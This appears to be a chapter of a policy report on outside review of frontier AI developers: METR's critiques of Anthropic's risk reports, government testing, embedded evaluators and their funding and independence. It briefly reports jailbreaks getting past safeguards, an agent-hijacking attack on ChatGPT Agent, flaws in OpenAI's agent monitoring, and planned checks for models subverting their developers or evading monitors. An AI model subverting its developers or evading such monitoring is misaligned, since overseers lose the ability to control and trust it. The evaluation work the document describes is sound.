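An auditor can settle many of these points from records. For example, Anthropic must publish a risk report within 30 days of the date it covers, and it published the August report on the 30th day. An auditor could also confirm that at least 200 employees received the unredacted report and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved the outside reviewers.

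Other commitments are too vague to audit in this way. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it must require a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained before it goes ahead. An auditor can check that someone wrote an argument, but needs a standard to decide whether it is strong. Accountants have accounting rules for this. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk management standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore has to rely heavily on the company's own wording, which may also be a problem for Illinois's compulsory audits.

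### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic says it is working towards comprehensive public review of its risk reports by outsiders. It must commission one only if the Trust asks, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's November declaration makes this duty harder to interpret, because Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models. Read literally, the duty may not apply until Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic's plans for this threshold separately include external review of its risk reports, so it would have trouble justifying a report without that review.

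Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The policy does not specify who pays the reviewers. They can read more of the report than most employees can, including everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons.

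#### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed published example of an outsider testing a developer's evidence. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. The review explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests in this area had saturated. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

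The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Suppose that a model able to replace a researcher would create a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If every employee thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, the expected risk would be 1 in 2,500 a year. If every employee put the chance at 0.1%, it would be 1 in a million. Employees would have answered "Unlikely" in both cases, although the second risk is 400 times lower. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

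METR also objected to how Anthropic handled the answers. Five of the 16 employees had initially given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the others, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had also told employees that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model met the threshold, and had described the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

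METR also objected that, even if the survey had been perfect, ruling out full automation would not have been enough to show that the risk was low. AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic reached its conclusion. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but it had not shown enough evidence to justify its confidence at the time.

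Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. METR (2026) had done the same in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In both cases it advised readers to use the review of the original, which lets the public see what the company's first version lacked.

#### What Anthropic removed in November

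Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both the February review and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. It neither used its veto nor redacted anything from either review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

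METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. That analysis would be especially useful to anyone trying to predict the next year of AI progress.

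The conflict between disclosure and secrecy is hard to avoid for this type of risk, because the best evidence of the danger is a detailed account of how AI speeds up research, which would also tell a competitor how to do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's word, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

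The reviews also came late. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The second review came almost four months after the date the report covered. METR could not have stopped the release, because its reviews are not binding. But Anthropic declared the threshold for automated research met five days after METR wrote that the company's models might already have crossed it. METR's work may have influenced the declaration, but the dates alone do not prove this.

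### Testing by government institutes

Government testers do not depend on a developer for their income. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart in November 2024. The two institutes tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the easiest cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. When the testers used jailbreaks, the model also gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

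OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI has since found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to attackers, but they then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time.

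Outside testers found a problem that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, and the institutes' knowledge of national security is another advantage. But outside testing does not guarantee a correct answer, since a less persistent team would have stopped at its first conclusion.

OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, so the institutes can report a problem, but the agreements do not let them block a model. The institutes test models and safeguards, which is different from approving the level of risk a company considers acceptable.

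### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that serious harm may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider who receives only the final version cannot check either, so Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies.

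Amodei promised this for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, in the essay where he called for slower development. He also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump, agreeing to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Under this wording, each company can choose its partner, and CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open.

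According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 October for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

#### Three levels of access at Anthropic

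Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is at the third, where six of its staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

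METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and may redact only within narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a new partner at this level makes some sense, but an evaluator that hopes for more access and freedom has a reason to avoid offending the company.

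#### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined its system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

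On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not lead models to attempt subversion
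- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

These claims could support a safety case about a model acting against its developer. They are specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the weaker promise in the White House accord. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

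Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches its staff, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The effect could be large. Suppose that five of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious fault. If evaluators interview 20 people at random, the chance that they meet at least one of the five is about

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

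With 200 interviews it rises to about 67%. If the company chooses whom the evaluators meet, it could be zero, even if the company picked the most senior people in good faith. A search of internal messages might reveal the fault without any interviews.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those employees may hesitate to speak after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations.

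Terms for publishing also vary.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
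| SecureBio at Anthropic, from October | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal, though readers might not learn what the information was.

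The published terms of these arrangements do not give evaluators the power to stop a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. An evaluator can still put pressure on a company by publishing a report, provided that it appears before the company decides. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are longer than the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

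### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

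Accenture would pass one of Anthropic's own tests of independence, because its revenue does not depend entirely on AI developers. It would struggle to pass the test in the open letter. If, for example, an evaluation brought in $10 million a year and the partnership $200 million, a harsh report could put at risk revenue worth 20 times the evaluation, even if the staff who wrote it had no role in the partnership.

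Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This arrangement removes direct payment from the developer, but a non-profit known for its inside access still needs developers to invite it back. Relying on the non-profits' own money also limits how much work evaluators can do, since donors would have to pay for checking companies that raise tens of billions of dollars.

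Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale could still give it a stake in its relationship with OpenAI.

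If a public body paid reviewers from a levy on all developers, their income would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they review. The public body could also choose the reviewers. Neither the September pledges nor the accord set up such a system.

### The developers' case for keeping control

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. A full account of how testers bypassed a biological weapons filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Details of training methods and computing power could help rivals build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. According to Reuters, the companies also worry that evaluators might pass secrets to competitors.

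These reasons better justify hiding some details from the public than from a reviewer. Anthropic accepts this distinction, since it gives METR material that it will not publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic still withholds the design of its models from evaluators, because they may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes are high enough.

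Anthropic compares its approach with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank. A bank that dislikes the findings cannot end the examination, while nothing in the White House accord would legally stop a developer from ending an evaluation.

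Developers are also right that few organisations can do this work. Anthropic says in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, and calls its own approach an experiment. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its experience makes it a strong reviewer, but if it tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it could miss that mistake at both companies.

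Some protections for trade secrets would make the shortage worse. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If five developers each wanted two outside teams and only four organisations were qualified, applying this rule to whole organisations would leave at least six of the ten posts empty. Separate teams within each organisation, like METR's at Anthropic, would protect secrets while letting the organisation work for several companies.

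Although the shortage makes reviews narrow and slow, it does not justify letting a developer choose its own reviewer or requiring employees to get approval before talking to one.

Courts may force developers to disclose information that a voluntary reviewer would never see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state has yet to prove these claims. Litigation could let it demand internal documents and sworn testimony, but only about events that have already happened.

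### Whether the accepted level is right

Anthropic asks its reviewers to judge whether a risk report has enough information and sound reasoning, and to say where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. Reviewers could therefore dispute Anthropic's claim that benefits justify the risks, though experience in testing models gives them no special authority on that question.

Anthropic may also divide a report between reviewers according to their expertise. METR has reviewed the chapters on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio has reviewed the chapter on weapons. Each can judge whether the ratings in the chapters it reviewed are sound. The overall verdict depends on adding the dangers together and comparing them with the benefits, which none of these three reviews covers.

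An auditor could at least test whether a developer applies its standard consistently. If a developer accepted a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths from biological misuse but delayed a model over a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack, the auditor could ask it to explain the difference. The auditor could also check whether the developer set its limit before seeing the results, and whether it consulted anyone who would bear the risk without sharing the benefits. A developer could pass all of these tests and still choose a level of risk that most people would reject.
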